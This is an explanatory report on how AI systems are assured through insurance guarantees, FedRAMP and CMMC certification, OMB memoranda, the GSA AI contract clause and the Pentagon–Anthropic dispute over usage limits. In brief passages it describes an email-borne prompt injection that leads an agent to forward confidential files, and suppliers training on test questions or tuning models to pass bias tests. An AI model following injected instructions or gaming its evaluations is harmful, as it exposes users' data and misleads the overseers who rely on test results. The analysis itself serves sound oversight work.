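Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish two kinds of drift. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X). For example, the invoice program could start receiving handwritten invoices. Concept drift is a change in the right answer for a given input, P(Y|X), as would happen if the customer reorganised its accounts and an identical invoice now belonged in a different account. The podcast Data Science Conversations gives a real example of drift, in which AI systems for valuing houses lost over $300 million because they did not adjust when prices fell.

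In *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (Thaler, 2025), Armilla's chief executive says the company can "project out the probability of that model failing" without years of claims data. This is plausible for inputs like those in the test, but it is much less plausible that Armilla can estimate how likely the inputs are to change, since that depends on the customer's business and the world around it.

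An insurer could run the invoice program on old invoices to see how often its error rate would have jumped. Suppose it examines one year of records from each of 20 similar customers and finds one jump. That suggests a 5 per cent chance of a jump each year, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.1 to 25 per cent, so the premium could reasonably be anywhere between about $700 and $142,000.

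Shorter policies reduce the problem, since the insurer can retest the system and change the price at each renewal. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) models the trade-off between renewal costs and extra risk for a system that deteriorates steadily. The best time between renewals is T* = √(2Cₐ/s), where Cₐ is the administrative cost of a renewal and s is how fast the annual cost of the extra risk grows. If a renewal costs $2,000 and the annual cost of the extra risk grows by $16,000 each year, the best interval is six months. Renewals and extra risk then cost a total of $8,000 a year, compared with $10,000 for annual renewals. The formula assumes gradual decay, so it would be less useful for a sudden jump like the one in the invoice example.

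### The same guarantee for 200 customers

Suppose the insurer sells this guarantee for 200 customers' systems and collects $5.7 million in premiums. If the customers' data change independently of one another, it can expect ten payouts a year, totalling $4 million, with a standard deviation of about $1.2 million. Payouts would exceed premiums in about 8 per cent of years, which an insurer can manage.

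If all 200 systems share one model and shift together, the average annual payout is still $4 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 95 per cent of years and $80 million in the other 5 per cent. One bad year would use up 14 years of premiums, so the insurer would need access to about $74 million beyond that year's premiums. If investors wanted 8 per cent a year for putting that money at risk, it would cost the insurer $5.9 million a year. The accumulation loading is meant to cover this cost, which would roughly double the premium to about $58,000 per customer.

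Most real portfolios would fall between these extremes. A customer that reorganises its accounts affects only its own guarantee, while a bad update to a shared foundation model could affect all 200. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, using public materials rather than actual contracts. They consider dependence on shared foundation models the clearest new limit on what insurers can cover.

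Munich Re's option to pause a guarantee would limit its losses. If the insurer noticed the shared failure after each customer had processed 10,000 invoices, and settled claims then, it would owe $40,000 per customer, or $8 million in total. But the customers would lose their protection just when they needed it. They could stop using the program, though that might be difficult for a company that had already dismissed its bookkeepers.

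### Which systems suit a guarantee

Munich Re describes aiSure as suited to frequent events that each cause a small loss. Fraud detection fits well because a system makes many similar decisions, and the customer eventually finds out which payments were fraudulent. Barker, another aiSure customer, values luxury assets that borrowers use as collateral and pays the difference if its valuation is wrong. Munich Re also lists an earthquake warning system, which seems a harder case because damaging earthquakes are too rare to provide many test results at any one site.

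Performance guarantees suit open-ended agents poorly. If users can ask an agent to do almost anything, nobody can collect a representative sample of its tasks, and a threshold for one task may be meaningless for another. Munich Re itself says that using one generative model for many purposes makes it nearly impossible to set a constant threshold. Outsiders may also try to trick an agent into misusing its powers, and their success rate can change as soon as someone discovers a new method.

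An agent's mistakes also vary much more in cost. Armilla gives the example of a procurement agent whose policy uses an order-accuracy metric. Suppose such an agent places 10,000 orders and gets 99.8 per cent right, above a threshold of 99 per cent. If one of its 20 mistakes is to buy 5,000 laptops instead of 50, a guarantee based on accuracy pays nothing. Basing the payout on the size of the loss would solve this problem for the customer, but the insurer would have to price rare, very expensive errors that ordinary tests seldom reveal.

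The customer can make the agent easier to insure by limiting what it can do. A cap of $10,000 per order and a fixed list of suppliers would make the procurement agent more like the invoice program. A company that wants a more independent agent can buy Armilla's liability policy, which covers agents' incorrect decisions, but the price would depend more on the underwriter's judgement and coverage would be limited to $5 million per model.

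## FedRAMP and CMMC as conditions of US government contracts

A large buyer can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier has passed a check, whereas a performance guarantee pays the customer after a product has failed. The US government requires such checks for computer security through two programmes. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers cloud services, which hold government data on the supplier's computers. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers defence contractors, which hold it on their own networks. Both can apply to AI systems that handle such data, although neither was designed for AI.

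### How FedRAMP works

A cloud supplier needs FedRAMP's approval to sell to federal agencies, according to Knox Systems' *FedRAMP News in 2026*. The supplier starts from a baseline, a list of security controls such as encrypting stored data and recording who has read it. The list is longer for services where a breach could do more harm. FedRAMP used to sort services into Low, Moderate and High levels, but Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026* says Classes A to D have replaced them.

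On the older route, called Rev5, the supplier describes how it meets each control and hires an accredited third-party assessor to check. An agency that wants the service sponsors it, reviews the evidence and decides whether to accept the risk. Other agencies can then reuse that evidence. Without reuse, a supplier with ten agency customers might face ten audits, but reuse also means that one assessor's mistake can expose all ten agencies.

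Agencies must keep monitoring the service after they approve it, and suppliers now have to send them "ongoing certification reports", according to the consultancy Winvale. Elevate Consult says assessors must complete two assessments every two years to keep their recognition. This should remove inactive firms, but it is little evidence of the quality of the others.

FedRAMP had approved 502 services by mid-2026, with 75 more in progress, and its director wants thousands within a few years (MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services*). FedRAMP (2025) reported that it had cleared its Rev5 backlog and cut its final review to under 30 days. That time excludes the supplier's preparation and the assessor's work, which come first. Costs are harder to compare because FedRAMP decided against publishing prices in its Marketplace, the public list of approved services.

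### Replacing documents with automated checks

Rev5 evidence is mostly prose, which can go out of date quickly. Suppose a supplier writes that all its administrators log in with multi-factor authentication (MFA), and an assessor confirms this in March. If an engineer creates an administrator account without MFA in April, the document becomes wrong, and perhaps nobody will notice until the next assessment.

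FedRAMP 20x, launched in March 2025, is meant to fix this. Aprio's *A Guide for Certified Cloud Service Providers CSPs Rev5 to FedRAMP 20x* (2026) describes it as a shift from documents that a person reviews once to continuous, automated evidence of the system's current state. For example, software could check every administrator account daily and report any without MFA.

This also changes what the assessor looks at. Under a 2026 proposal described in Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*, a "validated" label would mean that FedRAMP had assessed the supplier's process for repeatedly checking its own security. The label's value would then depend heavily on whether those checks are complete. If the supplier's software examines 40 administrator accounts and misses a forgotten 41st, it will report no problems every day. Someone still has to work out what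 the software misses, which probably takes as much judgement as reading a document.

Aprio expects 20x to let suppliers sell agencies the same product they sell commercial customers, instead of a separate government version that falls behind. This would be especially useful for AI products, which change often. But there is little experience with 20x so far, since FedRAMP (2026) announced the first full Class C certification under it only in November. FedRAMP will accept new Rev5 applications until June 2027, and existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028.

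The Marketplace now shows which providers are still fixing security problems in their services, and keeps a history for each product. But it no longer shows how often agencies reuse each approval, so outsiders will find it harder to judge how much duplicate auditing FedRAMP prevents.

### Why the Pentagon stopped relying on self-attestation

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, buys from about 200,000 companies. Many of them hold "controlled unclassified information", such as technical data about weapons. If hackers steal it, the government bears much of the loss, but the contractor has to pay for the security that would have prevented the theft.

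Since 2016 the department has required these contractors to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST, the US standards institute. It relied heavily on the contractors' own word that they complied. In 2019 the department's Inspector General found that contractors did not implement the requirements consistently, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Congress then ordered a common framework, and the department set up CMMC in 2020.

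The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits CMMC's assessors, says its own self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor" compared with the mock assessment and the official government assessment that followed. It also explains that self-assessment can fail because IT staff who report a security gap to their managers may be reporting their own poor performance. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in outside assessment, but its admission shows that even an organisation devoted to checking security can overrate its own.

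The Inspector General's finding is good evidence that unchecked requirements failed. It doesn't show that certification prevents breaches.

### The levels and the suspended phase

CMMC's demands depend on how sensitive the contractor's information is. The table combines GAO's description of the levels with their status in late 2026.

| Level | Information held | Security requirements | Who checks | Status |
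|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year | In force |
| 2, self-assessed | Controlled information that is not defence-related | 110 | The contractor, every three years | In force |
| 2, certified | Defence-related controlled information | 110 | A third-party assessor, every three years | Suspended |
| 3 | Controlled information on critical programmes | 134 | Government assessors, every three years | Suspended |

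Contractors at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. Phase I, which relies mainly on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. Phase II would have made outside certification a condition of many contracts from 10 November 2026, but the department suspended it on 13 July.

The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. On 3 September, the department told contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from new and existing contracts, MeriTalk reports. A task force outlined short- and medium-term reforms in October (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026), but the pause continued into December.

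In the meantime, the department relies on self-assessments and some government-led checks. According to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*, a contractor needs a score of at least 88 out of 110 to post a conditional Level 2 status for itself. A company that scores itself at 85 therefore has a strong incentive to inflate its score.

### An industry built on one buyer's demand

The department left private firms to build the capacity for these audits. The Cyber AB works under a contract that costs the government nothing, and contractors choose and pay their own assessors. An assessment firm must pass a Level 2 assessment by government staff before it can assess anyone.

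GAO counted 92 authorised CMMC assessor firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. By August 2026, The Cyber AB reported over 110 firms and over 1,100 assessors. The programme also had more than 50 training providers and over 2,000 registered practitioners, who help contractors prepare. Little of this capacity would exist if certification had not been expected to become a condition of contracts.

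The CMMC assessment industry was probably much too small. The Department of Defense expected 35 per cent of its contractors to need outside certification, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). That is about 70,000 companies, or some 23,000 assessments a year on a three-year cycle. Each assessment requires at least three assessors, so 1,100 assessors could form about 370 teams, and each team would have to finish more than one assessment a week. If each assessment took two weeks, the programme would need about 2,700 assessors.

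About 2,000 contractors had obtained CMMC certificates by August 2026, roughly 3 per cent of the expected total. The Cyber AB said the industry was on course to have enough capacity by the end of 2028. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) were less confident and called for thousands of assessors.

GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage. Officials told GAO that they could waive the requirement where necessary, but GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme. The department dropped the requirement for everyone four months later.

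The suspension seriously hurt firms that had invested in becoming assessors. One of them, in Florida, sued the department in December, arguing that it had bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*). Rishikof (2026), in *Rulemaking by Memo*, also questions whether a court would uphold a memo suspending the programme. Whatever the courts decide, investors may hesitate to fund assessors for the government's next security or AI standard.

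### What certification costs a small firm

*DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) cites department estimates that an outside assessment costs about $105,000. Meeting the underlying requirements costs a small business another $148,200 in the first year, and a larger one another $543,400.

Suppose a machine shop sells the Pentagon $500,000 of parts a year at a 10 per cent profit. It would earn $150,000 over the three years that a CMMC certificate lasts, but the assessment and first-year security work would cost $253,200. Unless it could raise its prices, the shop would do better to stop selling to the Pentagon. About three-quarters of the Pentagon's contractors are small businesses, so the department could lose many suppliers this way.

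But the suspension removes only the $105,000. The shop must still meet the 110 requirements, and that alone would use up almost all its profit. If the department mainly wants to help small firms, it could do more by paying for some of their security or giving them a secure government system to work on, both of which the Cyber AB mentions.

The Cyber AB also argues that small firms can cope, because about 80 per cent of its assessor firms are small businesses and most met the same requirements. This isn't very convincing, since a company that assesses security for a living should find the work much easier than a machine shop does.

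More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the department's review supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Contractors stood to save money, so this support is weak evidence about whether the assessments were worth their cost.

### The price of a false statement

With outside assessments suspended, the government depends more on the False Claims Act. This law penalises anyone who makes a false claim for government money, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. A company that signs a false statement of compliance can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee who knows the truth can bring the lawsuit and keep a share of the money recovered.

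The threat is harsher here than in cyber insurance, where a company that misleads its insurer may lose its cover but doesn't owe triple damages. Fuentes and colleagues, who advise contractors, argue that the suspension increases contractors' legal risk because they no longer get an independent record showing that their statements were accurate.

One contractor paid $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had submitted inflated security scores. That is about eight and a half times the estimated $543,400 cost of a larger company's first year of compliance. A company that cared only about money and expected to pay the same settlement would save by lying if its chance of getting caught was below about 12 per cent. Another case settled for $875,000. A small business that expected to pay that amount, and had compliance costs of $148,200, would break even at about 17 per cent. These figures leave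 out legal fees, lost contracts and later years of compliance costs, but they show why whistleblowers are so important. Every company has employees who know whether its score is true, and the government cannot inspect 200,000 companies itself.

The law is less effective against honest mistakes. The Cyber AB's weak self-assessments were apparently sincere, and the threat of triple damages would not have helped its staff see what they had missed. A settlement also comes years too late to recover stolen weapons data.

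### Paid by the assessed, and quickly out of date

Contractors seeking CMMC certification can favour a lenient assessor, as companies seeking AIUC-1 certification can, but CMMC better separates the other roles in certification. NIST writes the requirements, The Cyber AB accredits the assessors, and other firms carry out the assessments. Assessors must upload their results to a Defense Department database. The department could use the database to draw a random sample of certified contractors, re-examine them, and publish how often its own staff disagreed with each assessment firm.

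Keeping certificates current is harder, because a contractor that makes a significant change to its certified network must pay for a complete new assessment, even if the change improves security. Our machine shop might put off moving its files to a safer system because the move could cost it another $105,000. The Cyber AB wants to allow "delta" assessments, which examine only what has changed, along with continuous monitoring. Davies has also said CMMC should depend less on checks at a single point in time.

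GAO notes that CMMC still uses a version of NIST's requirements that NIST replaced in May 2024, and that updating the training and exams could take up to a year after the rules change.

### What a security audit misses in an AI product

Both programmes treat an AI product largely as software that holds government data. If a contractor puts controlled technical data into a cloud chatbot, the service needs FedRAMP Moderate approval or proof of equivalent security. If the contractor runs the model on its own servers, those servers must meet the 110 requirements. Before the 2026 defence authorisation act was final, Defense and Munitions reported that legislators wanted contractors to protect "artificial intelligence (AI) data" better. That requirement would still concern data security and would not require testing how a model behaves.

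Suppose an agency buys a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, and an assessor confirms that the supplier encrypts conversations, restricts access and installs security updates promptly. The chatbot could pass every check and still give one claimant in 50 the wrong deadline, or give worse answers to people who write poor English. If the supplier later switched to a less accurate model, its security evidence might not change.

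AI agents raise a problem closer to ordinary security. An attacker might trick an agent into forwarding confidential files by hiding an instruction in an email. Access controls limit which files the agent can reach, but finding out how often the attack works requires red teaming. The Cyber AB recommends adding adversarial testing to CMMC even for ordinary networks, because many contractors skip it to save money.

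FedRAMP's Marketplace now lists the outside services that each product relies on and how it uses them. This could help agencies see which of their AI products share a foundation model and so might fail together. Agencies have to ask for separate evidence of how often those products give wrong answers, for instance under the federal rules for buying language models.

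## US federal rules for buying language models

FedRAMP and CMMC cover security, so federal agencies need other evidence of how well a chatbot answers questions. Two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, set out what else agencies should obtain. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates government-wide contracts, has gone further with a standard contract clause that lets the government run its own tests of the product.

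### What OMB tells agencies to collect

The first memorandum, M-25-22, dates from April 2025 and covers AI purchases in general. It mostly concerns purchase terms, such as who owns government data, how an agency avoids depending on one supplier, and a preference for American AI. It also covers suppliers that add AI features during a contract, when an agency may want updated disclosures.

The second is M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which OMB director Vought issued on 11 December 2025. It covers large language models (LLMs) and implements the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order has two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers towards an ideology, and developers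 must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

Any new solicitation for an LLM must include terms on both principles. Agencies must request four things from every supplier and can ask for more if the planned use calls for it.

| Level | What the agency requests | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Acceptable use policy | Uses that the developer considers appropriate or inappropriate |
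| Minimum | Model, system or data card | Summary of training, known risks and benchmark scores |
| Minimum | Resources for users | Tutorials, developer guides and similar help |
| Minimum | A way to send feedback | An inbox or contact for reporting outputs that breach the principles |
| Enhanced | Training and configuration | Standing instructions to the model, content filters, red teaming, training done abroad, changes made to satisfy foreign rules |
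| Enhanced | Evaluation results | The supplier's bias tests and methods, plus scores for accuracy, honesty and helpfulness |
| Enhanced | Controls for the buyer | Tools for adding instructions, comparing models or showing sources |
| Enhanced | Changes by other suppliers | Filters, instructions or extra training that a reseller has added |

Among the minimum documents, only the card is likely to contain test results, usually from the developer's own tests of the model. A reseller may have since added a filter or connected the model to an agency's documents, and either could change the error rate substantially. The enhanced list of documents would show those changes, but each agency decides whether to ask for it. Vought suggests that chatbots for the public may need the extra documents, and warns that resellers can supply only what the developer is willing to share.

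The memorandum exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply its requirements to those systems where practicable. It also doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. Agencies that use a model under a free, open-source licence should do their own checks instead.

Agencies should label the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". The label helps an agency end the contract for default if a supplier refuses to correct a problem. It may also make suppliers more careful about what they write, because the False Claims Act penalises false statements only if they matter to the government's decision to pay.

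### Model weights and the December 2027 expiry

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Vought advises agencies to avoid, "where practicable", forcing suppliers to disclose sensitive technical data such as weights. An agency with a good enough reason could still ask for such data.

An agency can find out how often a benefits chatbot gives the wrong deadline by asking it questions and counting the errors, without having the model's weights. The weights would help more with questions that are hard to settle through ordinary use, such as whether a rare phrase changes the model's behavior. They would also let the agency run tests without the supplier seeing the questions. But every agency that held a copy would be another place thieves could steal it from, and some developers would probably refuse to sell on those terms.

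The memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it. Its advice on weights and the duty to request the four minimum documents would then end, but the executive order and the terms of signed contracts would remain. GSA's June draft offered suppliers firmer protection by putting it in the contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that, under that draft, a contractor would not have to disclose weights, proprietary source code or trade secrets.

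### The GSA clause from March to October

GSA published the first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. The draft prohibited foreign AI components and gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also prohibited the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's own policies.

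After companies objected, GSA published a much-revised draft on 17 June. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), the new draft dropped the broad licence and the ban on refusals. But it was stricter about the two principles. The March draft required "commercial efforts" to follow them, while the June draft required contractors to ensure that the model followed them.

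The final text of GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026 through a GSA memo, RGO-2026-01. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that it can apply before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and may add it to existing contracts (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes the clause's scope and the duties it places on subcontractors.

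| | March draft | June draft | October text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that a contractor provides or uses on a GSA contract | LLMs that process government data, except in common products or incidental uses | Purchases where an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to follow the two principles | Contractor must ensure the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
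| Testing | Government may run its own automated tests; contractor must provide the tools | Same right, but government must explain findings of bias that it acts on | Same right; contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools |
| Notice of changes | Within 7 days of identifying a harmful change; 30 days before changing an AI provider | Within 7 days of identifying a harmful change; 30 days before a planned material change | Within 7 days of identifying a harmful change |
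| Supplier vetting | Contractor answers for every AI provider in the chain | Due diligence, with separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Best efforts to vet subcontractors that handle government data |
| Liability for removing a system | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Reasonable costs, up to a cap that the contracting officer sets | At most 25 per cent of the affected order |

Suppose a consultancy uses a chatbot to help draft a report for an agency. The March draft would have covered the chatbot, and the June draft probably would have too if the consultant pasted in government data. Because the agency is buying a report and never uses the chatbot, the October text excludes the chatbot unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The agency could still receive a report with invented facts.

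The change in the accuracy duty matters more to companies that sell LLMs. No current model is always truthful, so under the June draft a supplier could have breached its contract with a single false answer. Under the October text, a supplier whose model has a high error rate may comply if it made reasonable efforts to reduce errors. The October wording is a little unclear, because the same sentence adds "must acknowledge uncertainty" without making clear who or what must do so, and apparently without the "reasonable efforts" qualifier.

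It is unclear whether the duty to vet subcontractors became stricter. Will presents "best efforts" as more demanding than the due diligence in the June draft. Wiley describes the duty as best efforts to conduct due diligence, which could be read as slightly weaker. Either way, contractors can use their subcontracts, records of their own checks, and attestations from subcontractors to show compliance. Much of the evidence about companies further down the supply chain is therefore self-attestation.

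The liability cap applies to the cost of decommissioning the system, or taking it out of use, after the government terminates a contract for cause. If an agency cancels a $2 million order and spends $800,000 removing the chatbot, it can recover at most $500,000. The provision does not compensate a claimant who missed a benefit because the chatbot gave the wrong deadline, so the claimant bears that loss unless the agency corrects it or another law provides a remedy.

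### What the government's own tests add

Suppose the supplier of a benefits chatbot provides a model card showing 96 per cent accuracy on a public benchmark. The agency takes 1,000 questions that its staff have already answered and runs them through the live chatbot. The chatbot gets 30 wrong, which suggests a true error rate of roughly 2 to 4 per cent for questions like these, a figure the agency couldn't have worked out from the benchmark score.

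The agency also chooses the questions, so the supplier can't prepare for them or report only its best results. The March draft treated the government's benchmarks as government data, which contractors may not use to train models. Without a rule like this, a supplier could raise its score by training its model on the test questions, without improving the answers claimants get.

The right to test covers the product as the government uses it, which is an advantage over most of the evidence in M-26-04. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private buyers to include the same right in their contracts and to try it out during a pilot, since a demonstration on a separate copy of the model may not reflect the service they will get.

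The clause leaves most details of the testing open. It lists bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" as possible subjects, along with anything else the government decides to assess. It does not specify the tests, a pass mark, how often to run the tests, or whether the agency's staff, GSA or an outside firm should run them. An agency can comply with the clause without testing anything, and a small agency with no AI specialists may well do that.

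The lack of a pass mark matters less when an agency wants to suspend a system than when it wants to punish the supplier. The June draft let the government suspend use until the supplier had dealt with the problem, and Will reports that the October text allows suspension "at any time". An agency could therefore switch off the chatbot after finding 30 errors in 1,000 answers without showing that 3 per cent is too many. To terminate the contract for cause and recover its costs, it would have to show that the supplier had breached an obligation. That would be much easier to show if the agency had written a limit into its order, such as no more than 20 wrong deadlines in a test of 1,000 questions.

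Ideological content is harder to test because people disagree about what counts as an error. If a chatbot mentions climate change when a farmer asks about loans for irrigation, one official might find that useful while another calls it unsolicited ideology. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* criticised the March draft for not providing a standard to separate ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. It warned that a company's tests for demographic bias, which some state laws increasingly require, could count against the company. According to Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, made a similar complaint about the final text. She supports testing for bias but worries that officials could call content "ideological" as a pretext for rejecting a supplier.

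Secret tests make this worse because a supplier can't easily challenge a result without knowing the questions. But publishing all the questions would let suppliers tune their models to the test. A sensible compromise would be to publish the scoring rules and some sample questions, keep the rest secret, and show a supplier its failed answers before penalising it. The June draft did part of this by requiring the government to disclose enough for the contractor to understand a finding and fix the problem.

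### A model update under the clause

Suppose the benefits chatbot answers 2,000 questions a day about deadlines and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. On 1 March, the supplier switches to a new model that gets 3 per cent wrong. The supplier reviews a sample of answers on 8 March and discovers the increase.

The supplier then has seven calendar days, until 15 March, to notify the agency. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it, and any negative effects the supplier found. By then the new model has been running for 14 days and has given about 840 wrong answers, 560 more than the old one would have given. The agency can suspend the chatbot, but it also has to find the people who relied on the wrong answers.

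The seven days run from when the supplier identifies the problem, so a supplier that doesn't test the new model may never have anything to report. The supplier also makes the first judgement about whether a change is serious enough to report, because the duty covers only a "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. One supplier might consider a rise in the error rate from 1 to 3 per cent material, while another might see the same change as a fall in accuracy from 99 to 97 per cent, too small to report.

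The agency could fill both gaps with its own tests. If it ran the same 1,000 questions every night, it would expect about 10 wrong answers before the change and 30 after it. It would probably notice the difference the next morning, even if the supplier reported nothing.

A separate provision could catch the problem before it affected any claimants. Zava explains that before replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 calendar days if the new version is major, or 15 if it is minor. The agency could test both models on its 1,000 questions, then refuse the new one or at least ask for repairs. This seems much more useful than the seven-day notice, although a contractor could make reasonable efforts and still fail to provide both versions.

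The contractor may have little control over the timing if another company supplies the model. In that case, it must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. Zava cites a real notice from 30 September 2026, in which Anthropic told developers that one of its Claude models would retire on 30 November. Under the five-day rule, a contractor would have had until 7 October to tell the agency, leaving 54 days to test a replacement. That is enough for the 30-day comparison if the replacement is already available and the agency has its questions ready.

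AI agents need different records because they can take the wrong action even when their written answers look fine. The October text requires contractors to provide a summary of the system's recorded intermediate steps, its sources, and which model handled each request. It cautions that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so the summary could show an investigator that an agent opened the wrong claimant's file but might not show why.

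### What companies objected to, and what they won

Companies objected mainly to the March draft's broad scope, the licence, the ban on foreign components, and GSA's decision to avoid formal rulemaking. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents government suppliers, argued that the ban was impractical because even American AI companies use foreign staff, data and open-source software. The June draft replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of models from US-controlled companies.

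The June draft drew over 75 comments. Palantir, a software company with large government contracts, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but objected to duties that contractors would have to pass on to developers of open-weight models, who publish their weights for anyone to download. Such a developer may not know that its model is part of a federal contract, and has no obvious reason to sign an agreement accepting those duties.

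GSA responded by making these duties depend on whether a subcontractor handles government data, which is close to what the chipmaker Nvidia had asked for. The duties usually wouldn't apply to a developer that only publishes a model. Contractors also don't have to pass on the foreign-control requirements for "fully open" models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as their weights. Open-weight models don't get this exception, and few developers publish enough to qualify.

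The final text mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", but contractors must still provide related documents and testing methods on request. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Will that the scaled-back version would have "significantly fewer harmful effects", but warned that an administration could still interpret the accuracy duty to suit its politics. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still sees provisions that could keep technology companies out of the government market.

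These concessions reduced what suppliers promise and what they might have to pay. All three versions kept the government's right to test, which suggests that suppliers found it more acceptable than open-ended liability. But GSA weakened the requirement that contractors provide tools for automated testing, which was mandatory in the March draft and requires only best efforts in the October text. Without such tools, an agency that has to enter 1,000 questions by hand is unlikely to test often.

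### How much suppliers should have to prove

M-26-04 relies heavily on suppliers to evaluate themselves. A supplier could test for political bias by asking matching questions about politicians from each party and comparing the answers. The supplier chooses the politicians, the wording and the scoring, and can adjust the model until it passes. If an agency asks for the enhanced documents, it will see the results and the method, but the memorandum doesn't require an independent party to repeat the test. The Defense Department's experience with security self-assessments led it to create CMMC, and is a good reason to doubt that unchecked statements are enough.

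There is a reasonable case for keeping the requirements light. Developers already publish model cards and acceptable use policies, so agencies can collect them at almost no cost. Suppose 20 agencies each pay a supplier $30,000 a year, and each wants its own custom evaluation costing $50,000. The supplier would have to spend $1 million and might decline to sell to them. Large companies could absorb the expense more easily than small ones, so agencies might have less choice. Detailed requirements can also become outdated quickly, as the security requirements under CMMC did.

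Light requirements make the most sense when the agency buying the model does its own testing. The agency knows which mistakes would hurt its claimants, and it can reuse the same test questions for every bidder and update. Agencies with similar chatbots could also share part of the cost by pooling questions. But if agencies collect the documents and never use their right to test, they will know little more about error rates than suppliers choose to tell them.

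### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government's largest confrontation with an AI supplier in 2026 was over how the military could use a model, and had little to do with test results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, and negotiations failed.

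In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. The designation went further than ending a contract, because it also restricted other defence contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work. Contractors that relied on Claude for that work would have to replace it, even if they did not object to Anthropic's terms.

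The department relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful. The judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national security work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. It does not overturn the California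 decision, which concerned a different legal basis. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering seeking further review.

The majority was concerned about what Anthropic might do in future, and evidence about Claude's current accuracy would not have resolved that concern. Regular tests could help a little, because a buyer that repeated the same tasks after every update would probably notice if Claude began refusing any of them. But testing can't rule out later changes or settle whether a supplier should be allowed to forbid a lawful use.

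The March draft of GSA's clause addressed the same disagreement through contract terms. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The draft's licence for any lawful purpose and its ban on refusals would have given civilian agencies much of what the Pentagon had sought. GSA removed both in June, so the October clause leaves suppliers freer to set terms of use than the first draft would have.

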